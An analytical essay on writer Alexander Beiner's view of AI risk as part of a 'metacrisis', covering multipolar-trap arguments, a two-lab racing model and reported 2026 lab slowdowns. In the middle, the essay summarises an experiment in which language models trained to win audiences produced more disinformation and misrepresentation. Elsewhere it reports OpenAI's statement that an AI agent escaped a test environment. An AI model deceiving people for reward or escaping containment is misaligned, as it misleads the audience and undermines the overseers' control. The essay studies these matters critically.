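# Alexander Beiner on AI risk and the metacrisis

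## Beiner's newsletter and the idea of the metacrisis

Alexander Beiner is a British-based writer and film-maker who publishes *Kainos*, a newsletter and podcast about culture, politics, psychology and spirituality. Artificial intelligence (AI) is one of his recurring subjects, though rarely the main one. He tends to discuss it alongside economic exploitation, bad political leadership and a loss of spiritual direction. He also connects it to the metacrisis, a term he and a circle of related thinkers use for the claim that ecological, political, technological and spiritual crises share underlying causes. On that view, a society would build a dangerous AI system for much the same reasons that it depletes its soil and weakens its communities, rather than through an isolated technical accident.

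### From Rebel Wisdom to Kainos

Beiner co-founded Rebel Wisdom, a London media and events company, in 2017 with David Fuller, who had made documentaries for the BBC and Channel 4. It ran until 2022 and had a quarter of a million subscribers, according to Penguin's *Alexander Beiner*. Rebel Wisdom's page on its founders says the company grew out of Fuller's interest in how ideas and philosophies evolve, and a wish to make difficult ideas accessible to a large audience. According to Second Renaissance's *Rebel Wisdom*, the company was founded on the conviction that there is a "civilisational-level crisis of ideas", with an old "operating system" breaking down while a new one struggles to emerge.

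Psychedelics are the other half of Beiner's career. He is an executive director of Breaking Convention, a long-running European conference on psychedelic science and culture, and he advises MINDS, a non-profit that investigates whether psychedelics can help people solve large collective problems. Breaking Convention's *Alexander Beiner* describes his focus as the intersection of psychedelics and "systems change". His 2023 book, *The Bigger Picture* (Hay House), is subtitled *How psychedelics can help us make sense of the world*, a broader claim than that they can treat depression. He takes a similarly broad view in an interview, Deep Transformation's *Alexander Beiner (Part 1)*, where he discusses a culture that has lost both its coherence and its sense of the divine, and recommends going beyond the intellect with practices such as meditation.

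The newsletter began on Substack on 5 November 2022, with the same title the book would have. A year later, Beiner looked back on it in a podcast introduction, one of eighteen in My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast The Kainos Podcast*. By his own figures, he had nearly 30,000 subscribers, and his 35 pieces had drawn more than 750,000 views, an average of roughly 21,000 each. Paying subscribers gave him a regular income.

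Beiner relaunched the newsletter in early 2025 as *Kainos*, which he describes as "an alternative media platform and studio" that makes films, articles and "experiences". Its first documentary, *Leviathan*, came out that June and starts from the question of why social trust is breaking down. *Kainos* also runs courses, breathwork sessions and live events for members, often taught by people he interviews. In May 2025 he announced that he would help run an eight-month course on systems leadership, whose other contributors included the systems theorist Nora Bateson and Daniel Schmachtenberger. Beiner uses the word "metacrisis" in his podcast introductions without defining it, so Schmachtenberger is the better source for what it means.

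### Metacrisis, polycrisis, meaning crisis

Wilberg (2025), in *Metacrisis and AI governance*, dates the theory to Schmachtenberger's work of around 2018 and reduces it to the propositions that humanity faces several catastrophic threats at once and that those threats have structural roots. The second proposition is most of what distinguishes the theory, since many people would accept the first and then work on whichever threat they know most about.

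Schmachtenberger and Hagens (2023) spend much of the first half hour of their podcast conversation, *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism*, on the roots of the metacrisis. Schmachtenberger argues that human-caused problems come from a growing power to achieve goals, "decoupled from picking long-term, wide definition, good goals". A goal can be narrow because it covers only some of the people affected, only the next few years, or only the one quantity that an organisation has the job of increasing. The better people get at reaching a narrow goal, the more harm they can do to whatever it leaves out.

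His example is an agency whose job is to end world hunger. Its next budget and its leaders' reappointment depend on its count of the people it feeds. Fertilisers and pesticides raise that count, but they can also damage topsoil, cause dead zones in the ocean and kill pollinators, and the count includes none of this harm. Leaders who refused to use them would have a lower count and risk losing their posts. Schmachtenberger grants that some people do harm knowingly, but in his example the soil is damaged even if everyone is decent and attentive to the job.

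This is the closest Schmachtenberger comes to a definition in that part of the conversation. He restricts it to problems that humans cause, so an asteroid on course for Earth would be a catastrophe but not part of the metacrisis. Within that limit the definition is extremely broad, because almost any harm that people have ever done can be described, after the fact, as the pursuit of a goal that left something out. This breadth makes the idea useful for connecting different problems, but it also makes it hard to say what a human-made crisis without this root would look like, so the idea does not yet explain much about any particular crisis.

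Nate Hagens, who hosts the podcast and works on energy and ecology, identifies a slightly different root cause. In Hagens's account, people organise themselves around profit at every scale, from the household to the world economy, and have handed their collective decisions to a market that doesn't account for the effects of growth. Banks also create money as loans without creating the interest due on them, so the economy has to keep growing to pay it. Hagens calls the result a "superorganism". Wilberg, summarising Schmachtenberger, gives the root as "Moloch", a nickname for situations in which competitors each act in ways that leave them all worse off. These accounts are compatible up to a point, since profit is a narrow goal and competition is a good reason for sticking to one. But they imply different reforms, to the way institutions set their targets, to the banking system, or to the rules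 between rivals.

*Polycrisis* means several crises that occur together and worsen one another, whether or not they have a common cause. For example, a drought raises food prices, the prices bring down a government, and the new government abandons a climate treaty. Someone can accept this whole sequence and still think the drought and the weak government had separate origins. The idea of a metacrisis adds the claim that the crises share a cause, so it can be wrong even if they do worsen one another.

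In practice, people often use "metacrisis" and "polycrisis" interchangeably. Hagens uses both, along with "human predicament", for the same set of linked risks. Beiner writes "metacrisis" in December 2023 and "polycrisis" in May 2025, with no apparent change in meaning. The strict distinction is still worth keeping because it affects how people should respond. Treating each problem separately while watching for knock-on effects makes sense in a polycrisis, but in a metacrisis it leaves their common source in place.

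How to treat the source is less obvious. In the comments on *The root cause*, a dialogue about the metacrisis on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good), one reader tried to list what "solving the metacrisis" could mean. The systems change category alone included competing versions. One was a single intervention that addresses every problem, perhaps an improved form of citizens' assembly. Another was a set of measures that strengthen each other, such as citizens' assemblies together with a universal basic income. The commenter acknowledged making up the category names, which suggests how unsettled the question was.

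The cognitive scientist John Vervaeke uses *meaning crisis* for a widespread loss of purpose and of connection to the world. The term describes how people experience life, while the other two terms describe what is happening to societies and ecosystems. Vervaeke taught on one of Beiner's courses in 2025, and Beiner says that Vervaeke's idea of an "ecology of practices" partly inspired a meditation he gives his subscribers. Accounts differ on whether the meaning crisis is one more crisis within the metacrisis or one of the causes of the others. Beiner leans towards the second reading, and in December 2025 he wrote of "deeper psycho-spiritual drivers" behind the turmoil of the period. By contrast, the agency in Schmachtenberger's world-hunger example would ruin the topsoil even if everyone who worked there led a deeply meaningful life.

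The last related term is *sensemaking*, which means working out, alone or in groups, what is going on in a confusing situation. Beiner uses it for much of what he does. For instance, after the American election of November 2024, he and the teacher Trish Blain offered a free "sensemaking" session, open to people who felt thrilled or devastated by the result.

### The same facts under each term

Social media is a good test of whether these words mean different things, because Beiner has returned to it for years. On The Jim Rutt Show, an interview podcast, he discussed his article about online belonging, and the conversation covered social media as a tribal battlefield, its addictive pull, the decline of voluntary organisations and the erosion of trust in institutions. In November 2024 he added that audiences had split between legacy and alternative media, and that people he talked to felt "emptiness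 and exhaustion" in their lives online. The comparison that follows uses these points as an illustration, and Beiner does not make it himself.

Someone thinking in terms of a polycrisis would see several troubles making one another worse. Distrust of institutions leads people to alternative news sources, the split audience makes elections more bitter, and bitter elections lower trust further. Each trouble also has its own history. Voluntary organisations, for example, could have been losing members for reasons unrelated to phones.

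A metacrisis theorist would look at the business model. A platform company earns money from attention, so it measures attention and gets very good at capturing it. It doesn't measure sleep, friendship or a shared picture of the news, just as the hunger agency didn't measure topsoil. Better moderation or a ban on phones in schools might well help, but the theorist would expect the same trouble to return in the next product, since the company would still be trying to capture as much attention as it could.

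In terms of the meaning crisis, the main problem is that people already lacked belonging and purpose before they opened the app, where the feed offered them a tribe and an enemy. On this view, regulating the platform would not give them belonging or purpose, and the remedy would have to be closer to community, ritual or contemplative practice. Sensemaking is the activity that suffers. For example, a voter with two incompatible news feeds has trouble working out what happened yesterday.

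These readings are compatible, and Beiner mixes them. In May 2025 he announced that he would stop his Instagram account at 69,000 followers. In *The Kainos Podcast*, he explained the decision by analogy with steady-state economics, which holds that endless growth is impossible on a planet with limited resources. He suggested that a culture may have a limit on attention, as an ecosystem has a limit on extraction, and that companies that live off attention always want more of it. This is a metacrisis argument, because he traces an ecological problem and a psychological one to the same pattern of growth. Yet he uses the word "polycrisis" in the same introduction, so his reasoning is a safer guide to his meaning than the term he chooses.

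### Two terms from AI safety, and where Beiner writes about AI

In AI research, *alignment* means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend, and *superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of thinking. Alignment is difficult partly because developers train a system by rewarding behaviour they can measure, and the system can learn to earn the reward without doing what they wanted.

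The best-known pessimists about superintelligence are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose thesis is the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die*, a review from the University of Texas's Ethics Unwrapped, holds that the many contingencies in their case badly weaken it. The reviewers feel qualified to assess only the book's claims about the human habit of ignoring catastrophic risks, for which Yudkowsky and Soares cite Chernobyl and the *Titanic*. These claims are about people and institutions, and they are the part of the book closest to Beiner's interests.

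AI takes up a modest share of what Beiner publishes. Beiner, in *Kainos*, put out twelve posts between 23 April and 9 July 2025, and not one has AI in its title. Among the eighteen podcast episodes from October 2023 to January 2026, AI comes up in seven introductions, in two of them only in a notice for something else:

- **1 December 2023**, "Why Myth Matters with Sophie Strand": AI, myth and the body.
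- **13 February 2024**, "A Dialogue with Josh Schrei of 'The Emerald'": AI as one item in a list of topics.
- **18 May 2025**, "What Truly Matters? Iain McGilchrist, Un-Social Experiments and The Leviathan": whether AI can become conscious, and a note on AI video.
- **8 August 2025**, "What If We're All Right? with Stephanie Lepp": AI art and the tensions around it, in a notice for the next interview.
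- **27 August 2025**, "Team Light Can Save the World", with the film-maker Ari Kuschnir: AI as a film-maker's tool.
- **17 December 2025**, "Domination vs Partnership with Riane Eisler": superintelligence, in a passage on what is and isn't inevitable.
- **8 January 2026**, "Sam Lee on Songs, Caravans and Nightingales": a notice for a workshop on making films with AI.

All seven texts are complete, but they are introductions to interviews, not essays on AI. Beiner wrote them to get people to listen, and most also advertise a course or a membership. They show what he connects AI with more clearly than they set out an argument. The word "superintelligence" appears once and "alignment" never does. Beiner discusses AI alongside the metacrisis, most explicitly in the Strand introduction, but he never says outright that AI is a symptom of it, so readers have to infer the link.

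## Why competitors race, and why power outruns wisdom

A company may build a technology it considers dangerous because it expects a rival to do so if it doesn't. People who write about the metacrisis treat the AI race as a recent case of this much older pattern. Their argument starts with the blogger Scott Alexander, who described the pattern in 2014. Schmachtenberger added an account of why the pattern gets more dangerous as technology improves.

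Beiner doesn't set out this argument in his podcast introductions. He comes closest in his remarks on Instagram, but there he blames an appetite for growth, which a company could have even without rivals.

### From the plough to the AI lab

In a multipolar trap, each competitor gains by doing what leaves all of them worse off. *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) describes competitions for one thing in which anyone can get ahead by sacrificing something else of value. Once one competitor does so, the others have to follow or lose. They end up in the same relative positions as before, but without what they sacrificed. Overfishing and arms races are standard examples.

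Alexander personifies these traps as Moloch, a god associated with child sacrifice in the Hebrew Bible. He took the name from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl". *MOLOCH* (2023), an article by Emerge, a group in Schmachtenberger's circle, traces the name from Ginsberg through Alexander to Schmachtenberger and calls it "trendy" in that circle.

In his conversation with Hagens, Schmachtenberger illustrates the trap with the plough. He imagines a culture that hunts buffalo but believes in the animal's spirit, and so refuses to castrate one and whip it along a furrow all day. Its neighbours are willing to do this, so they grow more food, have more children, get through the bad winters and eventually win. He admits that it didn't happen exactly this way anywhere, but argues that a technology that gives an advantage "becomes obligate", because groups that refuse it lose to groups that use it. He applies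 the same reasoning to prices. A firm that paid the full environmental cost of its copper would price itself out of the market, so "either everybody has to, or nobody can".

The trap is thousands of years old, but until the industrial era the damage stayed local. People hunted species out of a region or ruined its soil, and people elsewhere carried on. Industrial technology made it possible to damage the whole biosphere. Exponential technology, whose power keeps multiplying, increases the possible damage even faster. A capacity that doubles every year is about a thousand times greater after ten years.

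The wisdom gap is the distance between what a society can do and its ability to decide well what to do. Schmachtenberger thinks it widens because achieving a goal is an easier kind of problem than making sure it does no harm elsewhere. Achieving a goal involves one measure and one direct effect, but preventing harm elsewhere requires tracing indirect effects on things that nobody is measuring. Hagens gives the example of energy efficiency, which has risen 36% since 1990 while energy use has risen 63%, because people spend what they save on other things that use energy. Economists call this the Jevons paradox.

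Institutions are slow too, as people who run AI companies also say. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the Tolkien character who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree.

Schmachtenberger thinks AI speeds up races already under way. He expects new technology to hasten catastrophe more often than not while present incentives last, though he calls himself a techno-optimist about what people could build under different incentives. Hagens compares AI to the turbo button in a video game. An advertiser, an army and a mining company can all use it to do more of what they already do.

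Unlike the plough, AI also speeds up its own development. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it historically did. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

### A race between two labs

A small example shows how the trap works and what would get the labs out of it. Suppose two labs each choose to be careful or fast, and each cares only about its own score:

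| | Lab B is careful | Lab B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **Lab A is fast** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If Lab B is careful, Lab A gets 4 points by being fast and 3 by being careful. If Lab B is fast, Lab A gets 2 points by being fast and 1 by being careful. So Lab A gains a point by being fast whatever Lab B does, and the same is true for Lab B. Both go fast and get 2 points each, although they would each get 3 if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither lab is reckless or mistaken, and a sincere promise to be careful doesn't help, because the other lab still gains by breaking its own promise.

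A large enough penalty for going fast changes the result. With a penalty of 1.5, a fast lab gets 2.5 against a careful rival and 0.5 against a fast one, while a careful lab gets 3 and 1. Any penalty above 1 makes care the better choice in both cases. But labs have to expect the penalty to be enforced, which is why verification matters so much. If inspectors catch only one fast lab in four, the penalty has to be above 4.

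Governments have managed something like this before. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer and restricted trade in them with countries that stayed out. It was a case of "everybody has to", and it counts against any claim that institutions always act too late.

The other way out is to make winning alone less attractive. Suppose both labs come to believe that the winner of a race would probably have a system it couldn't control, so the lone racer's score falls from 4 to 2. Care then earns 3 against a careful rival and 1 against a fast one, while speed earns 2 either way. Each lab now does best by matching its rival, and care is the better choice only if the lab thinks its rival is more likely than not to be careful too. Both could still race out of mistrust, even though both would prefer to be careful. Promises and inspections help more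 here than in the original game, because neither lab gains by cheating a careful rival.

Real labs are harder to model because there are more than two, they can punish one another later for breaking an agreement, and nobody knows the true scores.

### An experiment on competing for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training language models to win over an audience makes them less honest. They had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Each task had 1,024 real product descriptions, biographies or articles for training and another 1,024 for testing.

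During training, the model wrote two versions of each message. Twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini with different personas, commented on the versions and picked one. El and Zou then trained the model on the more popular version and, in a variant called text feedback, also trained it to predict the comments. Afterwards, GPT-4o checked the messages for problems such as false claims about a product or invented facts in a news post.

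The clearest result came from Qwen on social media. After training with text feedback, its posts beat those of the untrained model in about 57.5% of comparisons, where 50% would be a tie. The share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. Harm increased in nine of the study's ten combinations of model and type of harm. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell from 7.78% to 5.53% with text feedback even though the model became more popular.

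Some of the paper's headline figures are weaker than they look. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% gain raised misrepresentation by 5.7%, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.41%. The election figures combine results from different models. When El and Zou trained Qwen to sell, one method raised misrepresentation by more than half, from 0.91% to 1.43%, with almost no gain in sales.

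The audience was simulated, but El and Zou also ran one test with people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

This is decent evidence for Schmachtenberger's point about narrow goals, because audiences rewarded persuasion and honesty usually declined. It is weaker evidence for the multipolar trap. The two messages that competed during training came from the same model, and no rival company's behaviour forced anyone to cut corners. The conduct of the AI labs is a better test of the trap.

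### What the labs did in November 2026

Anthropic has slowed down alone, which no lab would do if the two-lab example were an exact description. Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that someone would need to steal to copy it. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier development to safety work.

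Amodei called a six-week delay to pretraining "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, and adds that this is probably a slight underestimate. The estimate is low because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and pretraining can presumably use what the researchers learn in the meantime.

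As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into better models. Lifland expects more from this. If the company kept doing it while AI takes over AI research, he expects that full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They use the AI Futures Project's model, so their result is not an independent check. They say the effect is modest because researchers carry on during the wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

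If these estimates are right, the delay is only weak evidence against the trap, because a lab can slow down alone when it loses little by doing so. Better security is also partly in Anthropic's own interest. Outsiders can't easily tell what the company gave up. One commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, wondered whether Anthropic had finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway.

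Amodei is open to a longer delay but not to a full stop. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic would postpone the training further if needed, and quotes him calling a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable". Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley, explained the likely reasoning. Anthropic might think there is an 80% chance that things go well if it moves quickly, but only 60% if another developer gets there first. In that case, stopping alone would make the world less safe. But every lab can do the same calculation with itself as the responsible one.

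OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published its own proposal on the same day. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI argues that without shared rules, careful labs would fall behind. It also says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from a test environment.

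The company's leaders wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. In the two-lab example, their view would lower the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2 or less. If every lab held this view and believed the others did too, public commitments could do a lot of good. But the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. It gives the labs a reason to trust one another, but they would also need a penalty if any of them still saw winning alone as a 4.

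Many of the labs' own employees see the problem the same way. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 of them wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development. Lifland would go further, pausing AI research as soon as possible and then trying to negotiate a slowdown with China.

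Competition can also reward care, at least a little. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and says that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In the two-lab example, this raises the careful lab's score. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but objects that it works only if Anthropic stays near the front, and that staying there also encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence.

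The labs' conduct supports a milder version of the argument than Schmachtenberger's word "obligate" suggests. Competition has made slowing down difficult but not impossible. Both labs have slowed down somewhat, and both are asking for rules that would also bind their rivals.

### Moloch and capitalism

In a blog post asking why people who fear a catastrophe from AI won't discuss capitalism, the sociologist Mark Carrigan (2023) thinks that the name "Moloch" conceals the real cause. He criticizes the physicist Max Tegmark, who had said in an interview that Moloch was tricking people into the AI race. Carrigan argues that Tegmark sometimes uses "Moloch" as a synonym for competition between capitalist firms and sometimes as the name of a real force in the world. Neither usage explains much about why firms compete as they do, a question political economy already studies.

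Alexander had anticipated part of this. In a passage from *Meditations on Moloch* quoted in *Metaphysical Demons in Organizational Theory*, a slide deck about the essay, he grants that capitalism is "definitely a piece of it, even a big piece", but adds that it "doesn't quite fit". He also says nobody literally believes in the demon. According to the excerpts in *Notes From Moloch*, he treats the system as an agent because this "throws into relief the degree to which the system isn't an agent".

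The best reply to Carrigan is that the trap predates capitalism and occurs outside it. Schmachtenberger's farmers had no shareholders, and neither did the Soviet Union when it raced to build nuclear weapons. If every AI lab were state-owned, the labs could still face the same table of scores.

This shows that abolishing private AI companies wouldn't be enough to end the race, but capitalism could still be important to the race now under way. The two-lab example takes its scores as given. In reality, investors, liability law and competition for customers help set them, and people can change all of these. Anthropic, for instance, announced its delay less than two weeks after its stock market debut, and its new shareholders now help determine how much a delay hurts the company. Someone who attributes the race to Moloch could easily overlook these influences.

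The objection applies less to Schmachtenberger and Hagens than to Tegmark. Hagens puts profit at the centre of his account, and Schmachtenberger says Facebook would have been "a totally different thing" without its advertising model.

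## Beiner's diagnosis: abstraction, domination and disembodied intelligence

Rivalry and profit help explain why companies race for a prize, but Beiner is more interested in why anyone wants it. He gives his answer in pieces, in podcast introductions from December 2023 to December 2025, and never assembles them into one argument about AI. A reconstruction would run like this:

1. People think in abstractions, and after decades online many of them confuse the abstractions with reality.
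2. People who feel separate from the world try to control it.
3. AI extends both habits, because it is thought without a body and a powerful means of control.
4. Human culture can change, so the outcome is open, and superintelligence isn't inevitable.

Beiner explicitly makes the claims about abstraction, control and culture. The claim about AI is partly inference. He writes that AI lacks a body, and he lists superintelligence alongside extractive capitalism and bad leaders, but he doesn't say that people build AI because they feel separate from the world.

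### Abstraction and the wish to control

In May 2025 Beiner described it as a paradox that the human capacity for abstraction "frees us and traps us at the same time". It frees people because responding to a crisis requires imagining something that doesn't exist yet. It traps them because thirty years of the internet have blurred "the boundaries between theory and reality". The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead called mistaking an abstraction for reality the fallacy of misplaced concreteness. A school makes this mistake when it drills pupils for an exam, sees the average mark rise and concludes that they understand more.

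This is close to Schmachtenberger's example of a hunger agency that counted the people it fed and ignored the soil. But the agency's leaders could know their count was incomplete and still follow it to keep their jobs, while Beiner is describing people who have forgotten that a measure is not the thing it measures. Better incentives would help with the agency, but the people Beiner describes would need to learn to see differently.

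Beiner says a conversation with the psychiatrist and philosopher Iain McGilchrist helped him develop the idea. It led to an essay, "Ocean of Elephants", subtitled "How the tension between abstraction and embodiment is changing culture". Its title also includes trans women and "digital otherworlds", so AI wasn't the main subject. He called it one of his most polarising pieces in years, and said he had taken a more fixed philosophical position than he normally does.

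His remarks on bureaucracy, also from May 2025, come closest to joining abstraction to domination. Beiner was curious about bureaucracy as "an addiction to abstraction, and a form of spiritual domination". One can see what he means by thinking of an official who decides a benefits claim from a file. The official deals in categories, and the claimant has to fit one of them or go without. If an AI system then learns to decide claims from thousands of old files, it learns the categories and never meets a claimant. (The example isn't Beiner's, but it shows how AI could extend both habits at once.)

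Beiner also gives a more ordinary explanation for bureaucracy. Managers, lawyers and consultants have an incentive to create complicated procedures, which give them more work. That explains a good deal of red tape without reference to the spirit, and it's not obvious what the spiritual reading adds.

His account of domination draws on Riane Eisler, a systems theorist and lawyer who fled the Nazis as a child. In *The Chalice and the Blade* (1987), Eisler argued that many prehistoric groups lived in "partnership societies", where men and women worked together, communities raised children and the gap between rich and poor was far smaller. She argued that "dominator" cultures, ruled by the strongest, came later. Introducing an interview with Eisler in December 2025, Beiner wrote that the choice between domination and partnership underlies more familiar oppositions, such as left against right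 and science against spirit.

Beiner explains domination psychologically, as a response to a lack of belonging. He argues that people who feel like strangers "in an alien and uncaring cosmos" find this lack unbearable, so they try to control what they can't control. He thinks the remedy is to recognise that everyone is already part of everything, which he expresses with the Sanskrit phrase *Tat Tvam Asi* ("you are it"). He connects this to psychedelic experiences, which he thinks remind people how much of their own experience they create.

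Beiner cites no evidence that a feeling of separation causes domination, though it may well do so in some people. Fear of a bad winter would have been enough to make the farmers in Schmachtenberger's story of the plough whip a buffalo, whether or not they felt estranged from the cosmos. It also seems possible to feel at one with everything and still work at a weapons company. For now, the claim is a hypothesis about motives. An experiment could test it by comparing how people compete for real money before and after a practice that makes them feel more connected.

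### AI without a body

Beiner discusses AI most directly in a December 2023 introduction to an interview with the writer Sophie Strand, which My Podcast Data reproduces. He begins with "the medium is the message", the media theorist Marshall McLuhan's claim that the form of a communication matters more than its content. Beiner finds the same idea in creation myths where a god speaks or dances the universe into being, because people learn what kind of world it is from how it came about. He then asks what it means when the medium has no connection to the embodied world and sits in "distant servers and immortal algorithms".

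The word "immortal" refers to an idea of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. An ordinary AI model stores what it has learned as a long list of numbers. Anyone with the list can run the same model on other chips, so the model survives if one server is destroyed. In what Beiner calls "mortal computing", what a machine learned would be tied to its particular hardware and lost when that hardware broke. Each machine would learn individually and use much less energy.

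Beiner suggests that Hinton "may be touching on" the old question of whether a consciousness that doesn't express itself through a body is truly alive. He is right to hedge, because mortality and embodiment are different properties. A mortal chip could stay in a rack and receive only text, and a robot that walks around and senses the rain could run software copied onto a million other robots. Neither property would show that the machine was conscious.

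The answer also doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous. A system that isn't alive could still help someone build a weapon, or pursue a goal its developers never intended. The point about copying matters more here, because a model that anyone can copy is harder to switch off. Beiner doesn't make that argument. He is interested in what people lose when they treat disembodied thought as the highest form of intelligence.

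In February 2024 Beiner discussed AI with Josh Schrei, who hosts *The Emerald*, a podcast about myth. In his introduction, Beiner says they also discussed "why an animate worldview might be essential" for getting through the metacrisis. In an animate worldview, rivers, animals and mountains are presences that people have relationships with, not just resources. This fits Beiner's hope for partnership, but it complicates his doubts about AI. Someone who treats a river as a living presence needs a reason not to treat a chatbot as one. The chatbot's lack of a body might be that reason, though chatbots run in data centres, which are physical, use water and give off heat.

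A full essay from about September 2024, "Get Ready for AI Religions: Sam Altman, Transhumanism and The Merge", also dealt with religion. Reletter's *The Bigger Picture*, a directory page for the newsletter under its former name, lists the essay. Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used the title "The Merge" for a 2017 blog post about humans and machines joining together. The wish to merge with a machine looks more like a search for belonging than a wish to dominate, though Beiner doubts that anyone will find belonging there.

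### *Leviathan* and the breakdown of trust

Beiner's first documentary, the eighty-minute *Leviathan* (2025), is the longest statement of his social criticism. According to his synopsis, it confronts "the shadows lurking at the heart of our systems" before pointing towards healing and action. Its guests include the economist Yanis Varoufakis, the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff and John Vervaeke. Leviathan is the name of a sea monster in the Hebrew Bible and the title of a 1651 book in which Thomas Hobbes argues that people who can't trust one another need a ruler strong enough to keep the peace.

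One critic of *Leviathan* understood the film to trace the loss of social trust to abstraction and to a monstrous system that feeds on it. Beiner later said in the Eisler introduction that he had explored in the film how the dominator model is running out of things to "extract, control and mimic". He thinks there is room for something new as more people notice the model's emptiness. He also wanted the film to rebuild some trust directly. Hosts of public screenings could get a pack of conversation practices and physical exercises to use afterwards, and by May 2025 he had plans for screenings in 45 cities.

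In *Leviathan, a film by Alexander Beiner*, the media theorist Geert Lovink (2025) recommended the film to nettime, a mailing list for criticism of internet culture. He called it an "odd mix" of the technology criticism familiar to the list and a deeper "new age" reading of recent events, and asked whether it might be one of many possible coalitions against the politics of Trump, Wilders and Orbán. The mix could help such a coalition by bringing together people who read Varoufakis and people who go to breathwork classes. It could also put off both groups if the Varoufakis readers find the film too mystical and the others find it too political.

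David Garcia (2025), replying to Lovink, found the film ambitious and entertaining, and liked that it put trust at the centre of the present predicament. But he thought blaming the human capacity for abstract thought, along with the malign intent of a "faux horror" leviathan, "did not carry much explanatory power". He also thought the film borrowed too much from Adam Curtis, whose documentaries build arguments out of archive footage, and lacked Curtis's talent for surprising combinations.

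Garcia's objection to abstraction as an explanation is a good one. People have thought abstractly for as long as they have had language and money, so abstraction alone can't explain why trust would fall in one period and not another. Beiner had part of an answer before the film came out. In May 2025 he blamed the confusion of theory with reality, not abstraction itself, and dated that confusion to the thirty years of the internet. This gives him a cause that changed at roughly the right time. But it also means that the internet and the companies that profit from attention provide most of the explanation, and Rushkoff or Varoufakis could use them to explain the fall in trust without a monster.

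Trust also matters to the AI race, although Beiner doesn't make this connection. If two labs are racing only because they distrust each other, a society with more trust would be safer even with the same technology.

### If everyone has to race, how is superintelligence avoidable?

Beiner denies that superintelligence is inevitable because he thinks people can change their culture. In the Eisler introduction he calls human culture perhaps the most "malleable, fluid, contextual and alive" part of reality, and so the part that people can change most fundamentally in their lifetimes. He grants that people are also shaped by geographical and social forces beyond their control. A multipolar trap is one of those forces, and he doesn't explain how cultural change would overcome it.

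He may mean only that no law of nature requires superintelligence. This is true, but someone who put the chance of superintelligence at 95% could agree. The claim is encouraging only if there is a way out of the trap, and a change of culture could provide one in two ways.

It could change what the competitors want. If the desire to win comes from a wound that people can heal, healing it would make the prize less attractive, and labs that trusted each other would have no reason to race. But nearly everyone capable of building the technology would have to change. Suppose ten groups could build superintelligence, and each had a 90% chance of giving up the attempt, independently of the others. The chance that all ten would give up is 0.9^10, or about 35%. With only three groups it would be 73%. The real odds could be better, because cultural movements influence many people at once, but a movement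 that changed developers' minds in California might never reach those in Beijing.

Eisler's history is a problem for this hope, because if partnership societies came first and dominator cultures replaced them, then domination won when the two met, much as the plough did. Beiner points out that some partnership societies lasted a thousand years. That shows people can live that way for a long time, but not that they can do so next to an aggressive neighbour. The history is also disputed. In *The Myth of Matriarchal Prehistory* (2000), the scholar of religion Cynthia Eller argued that the evidence for a prehistory free of male domination is weak. Beiner could make his case without this history, since he says he expects a kind of society "that has never existed before".

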